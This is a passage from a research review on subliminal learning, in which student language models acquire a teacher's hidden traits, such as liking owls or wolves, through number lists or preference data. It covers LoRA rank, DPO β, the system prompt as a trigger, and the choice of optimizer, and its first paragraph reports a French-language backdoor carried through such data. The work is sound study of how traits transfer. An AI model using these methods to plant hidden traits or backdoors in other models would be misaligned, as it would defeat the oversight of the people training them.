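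More complex traits may need a few more directions. When Feng and colleagues repeated the French-backdoor experiment of Dubiński and colleagues, the backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and didn't transfer at all under full fine-tuning. About three directions of the teacher's change were needed to reproduce the full gap between its French and English log-probabilities. Letter counting transferred about equally well from rank 1 to rank 128, and roughly half as well under full fine-tuning. Each trait had only one teacher, so the rank of that teacher's LoRA update might also have influenced these results.

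### Does preference data reverse the trend?

Preference data at first seemed to show the opposite pattern. In preliminary results from July 2026, the same group used DPO to train OLMo-2-1B on ordinary preference pairs, which they had selected for a love of owls using the log-linear score. Transfer grew with rank, which would have been hard to explain if simple changes carry the trait.

The reversal had disappeared by November, after Feng and colleagues tested four preference datasets and measured the trait with ten story prompts. Wherever the preference transferred, students trained with LoRA acquired it more strongly than fully fine-tuned ones. As LoRA rank increased, transfer fell on some datasets and stayed roughly flat on others.

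A larger β in DPO, which keeps the student closer to its starting point, also helped up to a limit. On two of the datasets, raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened transfer. Raising it further to 0.64 lost some or all of the gain, although the students kept getting better at predicting which reply the dataset preferred. At 0.02 and below, students barely acquired the trait or stopped writing coherent text. Log-linearity explains why the selected pairs push toward the trait, but not which β or rank works best.

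### The prompt as a switch

The prompt at test time can matter as much as anything in training. Qwen2.5 uses a default system prompt when none is supplied, beginning "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud," so most students are trained and tested with the same prompt. Nief and colleagues varied the prompt in both stages, using the default, a version that names ChatGPT and OpenAI, and an empty prompt. The table shows the share of answers that named wolves for rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher. The original model named wolves in 8.9% of answers.

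| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

When the prompts don't match, the preference for wolves seems to vanish. The 12.9% and 19.9% in the first row are probably how often the original model names wolves under those prompts, rather than remnants of the trait. Students trained under other prompts named wolves at nearly the same rates.

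No prompt works best for every animal. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" and "Alibaba" with "Anthropic" in both stages raised the best result for wolves to 76% but nearly eliminated transfer for cats. Nief and colleagues found that prompts without a named character usually gave weak transfer. But transfer for eagles was stronger with a paragraph of nonsense about ceiling fans and carburetors (46% at rank 32) than with the default prompt (21%).

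Another of their tests casts further doubt on the original curve. They trained students as usual, with the default text as the system prompt, but tested them with that text at the start of the user's message. In the standard test, a rank-1 student named owls 0.6% of the time and a rank-256 student 2.1%. With the text moved, the same kinds of student named owls 34% and 55% of the time. This suggests that students at both ends of the curve had learned the preference, but the standard test failed to reveal it. Confirming this would require the original model's rate with the text in the new position. However, the new position alone probably doesn't make owls popular, because the rate at rank 512 was only 3% with the text moved.

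### Finding the trait by switching LoRA off

Nief and colleagues used the structure of LoRA to find where the trained student produces its preference. At every token, each adapted layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx. Removing the second term makes the layer behave as it did before training, and an experimenter can remove it at only some tokens and layers. The results still affect later tokens through attention, the part of the model that carries information forward from earlier tokens.

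This is how the group traced the preference to early feed-forward blocks at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. They also ran the reverse test, keeping the trained change active everywhere except at that word, and little of the preference for cats or eagles remained. This result is less conclusive because changes at different tokens can interfere with one another, and a smaller subset of the other tokens might still produce the preference.

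In students trained under an empty system prompt, which contains no such word, the preference depended on the markers that open and close each message, the only other tokens that appear in both training and testing. The preference disappeared in students trained and tested without these markers.

The location makes sense because the same prompt precedes every list in the training data. The student can use what it computes at "Qwen" when writing every number, so a change there can shift all the lists at once. Such a change works much like rewriting the system prompt. Hu and colleagues also recovered traits this way, by training adjustable vectors in place of the prompt.

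This result refines the steering account. The student seems to add the vector mainly at text familiar from training, because if it added the vector at every token, a new system prompt wouldn't remove the preference. The vector can work in more contexts than those that trigger it, since copying the early feed-forward outputs into an untrained model with the ChatGPT prompt also produced the preference. Copying worked at many positions but not at the last token before the reply, so the signal probably has to reach later tokens through attention.

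Token entanglement alone can't explain this switch. The output vectors for "owl" and 087 are the same under every system prompt, so any fixed link between them should remain when the prompt changes. The link could still help the trait enter the data, but something else must determine when the student expresses the trait.

### Adam or plain gradient descent?

Research groups disagree about the effect of the optimizer, much as they do about rank. With 10,000 lists, Blank and colleagues got transfer when they trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

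One proposed explanation for the optimizer's effect is that a small share of the LoRA weights have very large gradients. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 1 and a thousand others have gradients of 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight a thousand times as far as each of the others, so a learning rate low enough to keep that weight stable leaves the rest almost where they started. Adam rescales the updates so that all the weights move by similar amounts.

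To test this, Blank and colleagues ran Adam for one pass and recorded how much it rescaled each weight's steps. They then froze the 10% of weights Adam had slowed most and trained the rest by gradient descent with one shared scale. The preference still transferred, so Adam doesn't need to keep adjusting the steps as long as something keeps the outliers from dominating.

Other groups got plain gradient descent to work without this step. Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000 lists from prompted teachers and reported about as much transfer as with Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result in the same setting. Morgulis and Hewitt succeeded in four models with steered teachers, after searching over training settings. For Qwen they used a learning rate of 0.3, 1,500 times their rate for Adam.

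Feng and colleagues resolve part of the disagreement. They trained rank-8 students by plain gradient descent for about 4,500 steps at a learning rate of 3. These students acquired the preference for cats from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Students trained with Adam did acquire it from the repeated lists. These results would predict the failure that Blank and colleagues saw with 10,000 lists, but they don't explain why Nief and colleagues succeeded with the same number.

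The optimizer matters much less in small digit classifiers, where Blank and colleagues confirmed that plain gradient descent works well. The student classifiers match their teacher's exact outputs, so there is no sampling noise. They also usually train all their weights directly, whereas LoRA trains two matrices, A and B, and starts B at zero. The gradient for A is proportional to B, so under plain gradient descent A barely changes until B has grown. Adam scales up these tiny gradients, so A starts changing almost at once.

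The gradient theorem is compatible with both outcomes because it sets no minimum size for the effect. Success with 100,000 lists suggests that the effect also occurs in language models under plain gradient descent, but is too weak to detect with 10,000.
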